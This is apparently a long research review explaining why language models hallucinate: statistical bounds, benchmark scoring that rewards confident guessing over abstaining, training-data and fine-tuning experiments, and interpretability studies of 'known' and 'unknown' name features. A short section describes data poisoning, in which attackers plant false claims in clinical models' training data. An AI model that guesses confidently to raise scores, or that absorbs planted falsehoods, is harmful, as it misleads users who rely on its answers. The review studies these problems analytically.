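The third term accounts for chance in which facts the sample contains. If a corpus has 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of a person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20 per cent. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated base model must be wrong at least 18 per cent of the time. If the corpus had a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term would subtract 11.8 points and the minimum would be 7.7 per cent. The paper's summary of the example, that 20 per cent singletons mean at least 20 per cent errors, is an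 approximation for very large corpora.

The bound is also nearly as high as it could be. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that, with 100 million statements, would very probably be wrong at most about 20.1 per cent of the time. It memorises every birthday in its training data, including those that appear only once. For everyone else, it abstains at the rate found in real text and otherwise picks a random date.

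This algorithm makes no errors about the singletons, which matter because their number indicates how many other people the corpus has missed. The singleton rate is a percentage of statements, not people. If the other 80 million statements concern 8 million well-documented people, 20 million of the 28 million people in the corpus (71 per cent) appear only once, although the singleton rate is 20 per cent. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relation between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

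### Patterns, repetition and answers in the prompt

The theorem does not predict error rates for facts that the training data repeats. Most country capitals, for example, appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound is uninformative. In practice, models rarely get these capitals wrong.

A model can get a fact right without having read it if the fact follows a rule. For example, it may never have read that 572 is less than 120,523, but it can learn from other examples how to compare numbers. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic and see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about them. They make a similar argument about outputs that are unfaithful to a source text, since anyone who can check outputs against the text can also filter out those that fail. They add that when OpenAI developed GPT-4, it reported a larger reduction in this kind of error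 than in errors made without a source text.

Likewise, if a user pastes in a biography that gives a birthday, the singleton rate does not affect whether the model copies the date correctly.

The theorem does not prove that factual errors are more common than conflicts with the prompt, because it sets a minimum rate for factual errors but no maximum for other kinds. For example, a model could be wrong about 20 per cent of birthdays and still misreport half the documents it is given.

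The general bound also covers errors about things in the prompt, because a model can be unsuited to a task that has a clear answer. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The first word of each prompt determines the answer, but the model's prediction depends only on "out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time.

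Current models have subtler weaknesses of this kind. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues class DeepSeek-V3's error as intrinsic because it contradicts the prompt.

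The singleton rate doesn't explain why models invent references to books and papers, one of the most familiar types of factual error. Authors, publishers and libraries usually mention a publication many times, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Kalai and colleagues observe that these errors don't contradict the theory, which sets only a lower bound, and suggest that models may store titles poorly.

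### Assumptions behind the bound

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. This makes the model's task easier, and they expect realistic data to raise the error rate. The assumption also makes their proof relevant to the claim that web data causes hallucinations, because the proof shows that models can produce falsehoods without learning from false pages. The proof can't show how many more falsehoods those pages cause.

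The arbitrary-facts theorem also assumes that each question has only one correct answer and only one way to write it. This assumption fits a birthday in a fixed format better than a biography. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a longer response as an error if it contains any falsehood, but acknowledge that this treats a response with one mistake the same as a response with many.

The assumption that facts are random is harder to meet. Birthdays come close to meeting it, but many other biographical facts do not. In the Afonso example, a model that lacks the answer can still narrow the candidates and sometimes guess correctly. Names also offer clues to nationality, and job titles offer clues to education. The more such clues there are, the further the true error rate can fall below the singleton rate.

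The analysis also assumes that users ask about things in the same proportions as the training data covers them. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and write that error rates may be even higher when the assumption doesn't hold. But error rates could also be lower. For example, obituaries may account for many of the birthdays in a corpus, but users probably ask about celebrities far more often than about people known only from an obituary.

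The most important limit is that the theorem is about base models, while most people use assistants that have been through post-training. The calibration term δ may be large for these assistants, which would remove the bound. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and write in the 2026 version that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". By "poorly calibrated" they mean that the models' probabilities differ from those of ordinary text, in which people seldom write "I don't know".

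### New statements and breadth

The 2025 theorem extends an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala, who considered models that generate text without a prompt and do not abstain. They give the example of a post saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the restaurant had good reviews. Predicting such a sentence might be useful in a phone keyboard, but if a model makes one up, the lunch it describes almost certainly never happened.

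They proved that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the hallucination rate is at least

(share of facts seen exactly once) − (miscalibration) − 300F/H − 7/√n

Here F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible false ones and n is the size of the training set. If half of such lunch posts appear only once, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of the lunch posts it generates. This version assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of appearing.

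Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the total probability that a model in this framework gives to statements outside its training data. Hallucination always involves innovation, because the framework treats everything in the training data as true. They prove that innovation also leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated.

The reason is that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Suppose a thousand of a million unseen statements are true, and a model cannot tell which. If it puts 10 per cent of its output on unseen statements, then on average 9.99 per cent of its output will be false. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows, which left open whether enough data could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound does not weaken, so more data would not eliminate hallucination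 in a model that keeps producing unseen statements.

In their framework, if the source is Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination, even if it is correct. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves no room for inference. A model that has read that Dulce was Afonso's mother can infer that Afonso was Dulce's son, even if it has never seen that sentence. The result therefore applies to arbitrary facts and has little bearing on conclusions that follow from what a model has learned.

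A model that only repeated its training data would avoid innovation but be of little use. Research on language generation in the limit studies how much a system can say without making errors. In this setting, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings. An adversary chooses one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must output a string not yet shown, and the goal is for that string to be valid.

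*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a 2024 proof by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that an algorithm can stop making errors after a finite time for any countable collection of languages (one that can be put in a numbered list). But their algorithm might produce only a vanishing share of the target language. Kleinberg and Wei later raised this share, called breadth, to one half. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may reveal strings that the algorithm would otherwise have produced.

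Panigrahi and colleagues allow an algorithm to keep making errors forever at a limited rate. They prove that for any rate above zero, there is an uncountable collection that an algorithm can handle at that rate but no lower. They also prove that for at least one collection, breadth must stay at zero however many errors the algorithm makes, so accepting more hallucinations does not always make a system's output more varied.

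These results have little direct bearing on chat assistants. The languages that computer programs can generate form a countable collection, so the new hierarchies involve languages that no program can generate. For countable collections, errors can eventually stop at a breadth of one half, although nobody can say in advance when. Kalai and colleagues cite other work in which the trade-off is harsher because the model must cover the full range of valid output. For many collections, such a model either produces invalid strings or misses some valid ones.

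### Why assistants keep guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability q of being correct, guessing scores q points on average and abstaining scores zero. Guessing therefore never does worse on average than abstaining, and even a 1 in 365 chance of getting a birthday right raises the expected score.

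"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores responses from 1 to 10 and might give "I don't know" a 3 or 4, while a fair response with some hallucinations gets a 5 or 6.

A leaderboard that reports only accuracy can favour a model that makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0 per cent, so o4-mini would rank higher. But o4-mini answered 76.8 per cent wrongly, compared with 20.8 per cent for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the questions.

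The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the prompt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q)L

This is positive when q is greater than L/(1 + L). For a model to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, L/(1 + L) must equal t, so L = t/(1 − t).

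For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty L for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with 80 per cent confidence should answer, since its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70 per cent, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75 per cent, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A random guess at a birthday would lose almost 3 points on average.

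The net score in AA-Omniscience sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, at 1 point, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50 per cent. The half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest would lower this threshold to one third.

Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have used similar penalties for wrong answers, and they tell candidates the rule in advance. Kalai and colleagues want prompts to state the penalty too, because the right penalty depends on the situation. A wrong expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. If told the penalty, a single model can in principle do well at any level of it by adjusting how often it abstains. They also want these rules added to mainstream benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test can't outweigh many accuracy tests.

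The 2026 version tests how the scoring rule affects the case for a simple remedy. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table shows average scores before and after adding this check.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
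| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check raised every score. The gains in the middle column come from a different procedure, in which the prompt states that errors carry no penalty and the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

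When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 for a mistake, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating a penalty is evidently not enough to make current models abstain as often as they should.

This experiment shows what different scoring rules reward, but it did not train any model under them, so it can't establish how much of the hallucination in today's assistants comes from accuracy tests. In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but do encourage guessing. A developer can still release a model that abstains often, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini, even though abstaining lowers its accuracy score. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which competes on public leaderboards but also chooses the rewards it uses in training.

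Benchmarks are probably not the only reason models guess. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. Developers who train models on such preferences could reward guessing even if every benchmark penalised it.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a different kind of argument, based on the theory of what computers can calculate. It assumes a function f that gives the only correct output for every possible input. A model counts as hallucinating if, however much training it has had, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

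The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. All the models in some family, at every stage of training, can be listed as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The function f, which gives the correct outputs, is then defined so that f(s₀) differs from h₀'s output on s₀, f(s₁) differs from h₁'s output on s₁, and so on. Every model in the list is therefore wrong on at least one input.

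A small change to f makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs. If f(s₅), for example, differs from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to h₅, and f follows the same rule on every other input, then each model hₙ is wrong on every input from sₙ onwards. Since the list could also consist of the training stages of a single model, Xu and colleagues conclude that any computable model will hallucinate, whatever its design or training data.

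Xu and colleagues' proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. It shows that no single training procedure can succeed for every possible f. The proof constructs f to disagree with the models, so each family of models has its own f on which it fails. It does not show that a model must fail on a particular f that people care about, such as the capitals of the world's countries. For any computable f, there is also a program that calculates it without error.

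The errors may also hardly matter in practice. Suzuki and He (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs while the probability of meeting one can be made as small as one likes, given enough good training data. For example, a model that failed only on prompts longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many inputs, but few users would notice. They argue that the diagonal argument therefore cannot explain the errors people see.

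Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They describe a simple system with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Kalai and Vempala had also warned in 2024 that their theorem "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

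This reply doesn't refute Xu and colleagues, because the two groups define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues treat f(s) as the only correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use a definition closer to ordinary usage, under which it is a valid answer.

Imamura accepts that a system can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, and asks how many questions it can still answer. He considers only yes-or-no questions and counts an answer as a hallucination only if it is definite and wrong.

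His example is a formal mathematical theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. Some statements can be proved in the theory, some can be disproved, and others can be neither proved nor disproved. No program that always answers or abstains can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if any response is allowed for the rest. If such a program is never wrong about the provable and disprovable statements, it must abstain on some of them.

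The obstacle does not arise in simpler areas, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can settle every question. Imamura adds that a real language model may still get the answers wrong. His theorem also does not predict how often an assistant would have to abstain on ordinary questions about people, places or medicines, which depends on what the model has learned and how well it can recognise what it has not.

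## Experiments on training data and model internals

According to the mathematical results, a model trained only on true sentences can still state falsehoods. Researchers have shown this by changing one part of training, such as how often a fact appears or when it first appears, and then counting the model's wrong answers. Others have altered signals inside a trained model, causing it to invent an answer instead of refusing. All these experiments compare the model's answers with known correct ones, so they concern factual errors rather than conflicts with a source text.

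### How often a fact appears

The singleton theorem is about facts that appear once, but facts that appear ten or twenty times can also be hard to recall. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this with trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, since in a sample of 300 documents found this way, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27 per cent had something relevant.

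"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" reports tests of BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of base models with public training data. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55 per cent when about 10,000 did. The prompts included examples of answered questions but none of declining to answer, so most of the wrong answers were probably guesses. Questions about rare facts were not harder in themselves, since on a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on the rarest facts.

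This correlation could have other causes, so Kandpal and colleagues also changed the training data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web pages. They then chose 100 questions from each band of document counts (one to ten, ten to a hundred and so on), deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents, even though no false pages had been added to its training data. Both models did badly on questions that had lost only a few. The deletions removed about 30 per cent of C4 and shortened the training to match, which may explain a small part of the fall in accuracy.

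Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need a quadrillion parameters to answer such questions well, though another passage of the same paper gives more than a quintillion. Neither figure is a good guide to current models, since Gemini 3 Pro almost certainly has far fewer parameters and answered 76 per cent of the deliberately difficult FACTS questions from memory. However, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia write in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent facts.

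Giving even the older GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer largely solved their problem with rare facts. With the passage, they were most accurate on the rarest facts, as people were.

### How many facts fit in a model

A model might fail on rare facts because its weights have no room for them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured models' storage capacity in bits. One bit identifies one of two equally likely options, so identifying one of 300 equally likely universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. These details take about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. Because they are random, a model can't work them out and has to store them.

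*Physics of Language Models* reports experiments on GPT-2-type models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, trained on biographies. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per parameter. The measure is still in use, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that pass text through the same layers several times.

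At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. If they are right, a large model that gets a Wikipedia fact wrong was probably trained on that fact too few times, or trained mostly on other material.

They filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of people who were not of interest, to imitate web text that nobody would ask about, such as product serial numbers. The table compares how much these models stored about the people of interest with how much models stored when they were trained only on those people and saw each one 100 times.

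| Other seven eighths of the text | Appearances of each useful fact | Amount stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 1/20 |
| 100 million people | 300 | 1/3 |
| 100 million people | 600 | 2/3 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| 1,000 people, many times each | 100 | No loss |
| 100 million people, useful texts marked | 100 | 1/2 |
| 100 million people, useful texts marked | 300 | No loss |

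The biographies of 100 million people greatly reduced what the models learned from the useful biographies, even though each of these people appeared less than once on average and the models learned almost nothing about them. In the last two rows, a special token at the start of each useful biography prevented most of the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to a web address such as wikipedia.org, and suggest that developers put the address at the start of every page. None of the extra biographies was false, so even an accurate web page can make a model less accurate about other subjects.

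The wording of the training text also affects which facts a model can use. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that a model trained on only one biography per person, in fixed wording, can complete that text but can answer almost no questions about the person, even though the facts are stored in its weights.

Many developers save memory by storing each parameter of a trained model less precisely, which can lose facts. Rounding to 8 bits did no harm in these experiments, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. A compressed model may therefore get facts wrong that the original got right.

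### Confident errors about strangers

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a model with 44 million parameters as it learned from similar biographies. It first learned which cities, universities and employers were common. Then it stopped improving for a long time, and this plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. It learned which facts belonged to which person only after the plateau.

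During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that connect a person's name to facts about them. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the training data much more often than others. But this uneven mixture slowed learning after the plateau, because the model took longest to learn about the people who appeared least often.

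The researchers also tested the model on people absent from its training data. The best it can do for such a person is to assign each birth city a probability equal to the share of the population born there. But as soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to give specific wrong details about unseen people with too much confidence. It was still less confident about them than about people it had seen, so its probabilities gave some indication of which answers to doubt.

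The training text was entirely true, so false text can't explain these errors. However, every biography stated every detail, so the model had no examples of "I don't know" and could not have learned to abstain. The post-training of current assistants does include such examples.

### Repeating facts on purpose

According to Kalai and Vempala's theorem, the minimum rate of false statements rises with the singleton rate and falls as a model becomes less calibrated. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested both parts in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with very simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the item before it. They trained these models on 10,000 statements about films, each naming an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, false statements rose from almost none to about half of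 the output. This is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose, which lowers the minimum.

They then fine-tuned four small pretrained models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples. Again, models trained on data with fewer singletons made fewer false statements.

To test the second part of the prediction, they kept the singleton rate at about 28 per cent and deliberately made T5-small overconfident by repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 per cent. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition raised the rate, while early repetition lowered it by 8 to 10 per cent. Current assistants mostly resemble GPT-2 in design, so the effect on them is probably closer to the smaller reduction.

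Even that reduction may do little to help someone who asks a question. The experiment measured the hallucination rate in biographies that the model wrote without being asked about anyone in particular, and a model can lower that rate by writing more often about the people it has seen repeatedly. When Miao and Kearns separately tested recall of particular facts, T5-small's error rate stayed about level after the repetition but kept falling with ordinary training. They also warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

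### From invented people to frontier models

With invented biographies, researchers know exactly what text the model was trained on, which outsiders can't know about a frontier model. Because the facts are random, the model can't infer them, so a correct answer must come from memory. These experiments are therefore good evidence that rare or missing facts can cause false statements even when the training text contains nothing false. The deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues supports the same conclusion with real web pages and a much larger model.

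These experiments are a poor basis for estimating how large the effect is in a frontier model, because they used small models. One had 44 million parameters, and the largest for which Allen-Zhu and Li established the limit of 2 bits per parameter had half a billion. T5 and GPT-2, in which late repetition had opposite effects, are also small. Real facts also come with clues, and different pages may contradict each other about them. The three stages of learning seem more likely to carry over, because Zucchet and colleagues found them again when they varied the model's size, its design and the number of people in the training data.

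### New facts after pretraining

Fine-tuning examples often contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining, and many researchers suspected that such examples teach a model to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google.

The researchers first tested which facts the model could already recall. They put each question to it in ten different prompts and collected its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each prompt. They called a fact "highly known" if the most likely answer was right in every prompt, "maybe known" if it was right in only some prompts, and "weakly known" if only sampled answers were ever right. Facts that the model never got right were "unknown". For example, when asked where Benedict is, the model answered Louisiana,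 Texas and other states, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different types of fact and tested each copy on other questions. The table gives accuracy at the best stopping point (usually after 5 to 10 passes through the examples) and after 50 passes.

| Facts in the fine-tuning examples | All test questions | Highly known test questions |
|---|---|---|
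| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning on facts it did not know, the model correctly answered only 56 per cent of the questions it had reliably got right before. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. Fine-tuning worked best with examples the model had previously got right only some of the time.

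Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results for mixtures of known and unknown facts:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

k is the share of all fine-tuning examples that are known facts the model has learned to answer, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If the model has learned all the examples, the formula gives an accuracy of 44.2 per cent when all of them are known and 36.4 per cent when half are unknown. Accuracy measures hallucination only indirectly, since it falls whether a model answers wrongly or abstains, but these models had little reason to abstain.

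Zucchet and colleagues' experiments on a small model show how the damage might occur. When they fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped only partly. The attention patterns barely changed, so the loss probably occurred in the feed-forward layers, where the model stores associations between names and facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also describes a finding that a model that has learned new facts becomes more likely to give the new answers even in unrelated contexts.

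The way developers label unfamiliar examples in training data affects what a model does when it lacks the answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version of the training data, the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model then divided its probability between B and C on other unfamiliar questions, whatever the right answer was, but still favoured the right letter on familiar ones.

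The same method can teach a model to abstain. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions chosen at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. To choose the right examples, a developer therefore has to know which facts the model lacks.

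Kang and colleagues also trained the model with a reward of 2 points for a right answer and minus 3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored minus 3 under one rule and zero under the other. Guessing is therefore never worse on average than abstaining under the first rule, but under the second it is better only when the model's best guess has more than a 60 per cent chance of being right. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained under the first rule guessed, while the one trained under the second increasingly abstained. This result follows from Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring. Penalising abstention as heavily as error can evidently lead a model to guess, at least one with 7 billion parameters.

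### Planted falsehoods

An attacker can make a model give wrong answers by adding false statements to its training data. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* calls this data poisoning and warns that clinical models are vulnerable because they learn mainly from public material such as web pages. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) also treats deliberate misinformation as a threat to medical models.

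A model that repeats a false claim planted in its training data has learned that data correctly, so by the HalluLens definition it makes a factual error but doesn't hallucinate. A successful attack shows that false text can cause false answers. It doesn't show what share of an ordinary model's errors comes from false text, because the attacker picks the subject and can repeat the claim as often as necessary, unlike people who make honest mistakes on the web.

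Scattered falsehoods in training data probably do less harm than repeated ones. Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write 40 versions of each invented person's biography, and it sometimes added made-up details that differed between versions. Models trained on these texts still stored nearly 2 bits of information per parameter about the original facts. A planted claim that stays the same across many wordings is more like those original facts, which the models learned well.

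### Signals for known and unknown names

A model that hasn't learned a fact could still abstain if its internal activity marked the fact as missing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For every token, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that translate this list into a small number of active "features", many of which correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

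Researchers asked language models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. In the models' middle layers, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine" activated a "known" feature, while Wilson Brown, an invented player, and "Turquoise Submarine" activated an "unknown" one.

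Changing these features changed the answers. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it already refused to answer. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, it refused nearly all of them. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and editing the weights to stop the model producing the "unknown" signal reduced them greatly. In single examples, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, and strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

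The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the features they found also controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training thus seems to have connected refusal to a signal that pretraining had already created.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic assistant released in October 2024. Outside the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When they asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

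In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group so the model can reply "Basketball". Anthropic calls reluctance to speculate Claude's default behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical".

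Some tests did not fit this account. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the changes had to be very large compared with normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their published examples from those successes.

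### A familiar name and a missing fact

These signals respond largely to names, even when the question is about a particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

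Together with the research on recall, the Karpathy case suggests how such an error happens:

1. Attention combines the tokens of the name, and the model's layers add what the weights retain about its owner, such as that he works on deep learning.
2. The familiar name activates some of the "known answer" features. In this case they were weaker than for Michael Jordan.
3. These features suppress the "can't answer" group, so an apology becomes less probable.
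4. Later layers favour the title of a paper because the question asks for one. If the weights don't link Karpathy firmly to any title, well-known titles from his field get most of the probability.
5. The software picks one of them.

When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. The signal for a familiar name had apparently helped stop the model from declining to answer, which would have been the correct response.

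The document counts by Kandpal and colleagues fit this explanation. For questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, accuracy was unrelated to how many documents mentioned the subject alone. A person's fame doesn't help a model recall an obscure fact about them, but it can make the model more likely to answer. The same mechanism could explain the HalluHard result for obscure real titles.

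A signal that covered the whole question would be more useful than one for the name alone. Ferrando and colleagues found a possible one in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model. The strength of one feature just before the answer began tended to differ between right and wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, this strength could be used to identify the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time. The feature is also active in sentences about undisclosed information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

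The model's internal activity therefore contained some sign of the error, but the model answered anyway. Asking it directly may not reveal that sign. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, city or song, it favoured "Yes" even for names it had got every fact wrong about.

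## Studies of false and outdated text in web training data

Most of the experiments with invented people used training text without errors, but developers pretrain their models largely on web pages, which contain errors. Researchers have searched several large web collections and found false, outdated and machine-written text, as well as propaganda. Few of their studies connect such text to a model's wrong answers, and the connection is clearest for outdated pages. When a model states something that was never true, the correct fact was often in its training data as well.

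### From web pages to training text

Most developers take training data from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of public web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. Blogspot, Wikipedia and eBay are among the most common sites. The archive has no pages that require a login, so it lacks much of social media.

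Developers throw most of this material away. FineWeb, an open collection of 15 trillion tokens, comes from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the main steps:

1. Software extracts the text from each saved page.
2. A blocklist removes adult sites, a classifier keeps pages that are probably in English, and simple rules remove repetitive or low-quality text.
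3. A program looks for near-identical pages within each snapshot and removes the extra copies.
4. More rules, most of them from an older collection called C4, remove further low-quality text.

None of these steps tests whether a sentence is true or when somebody wrote it. A fluent page that gives the wrong year for a battle passes all of them.

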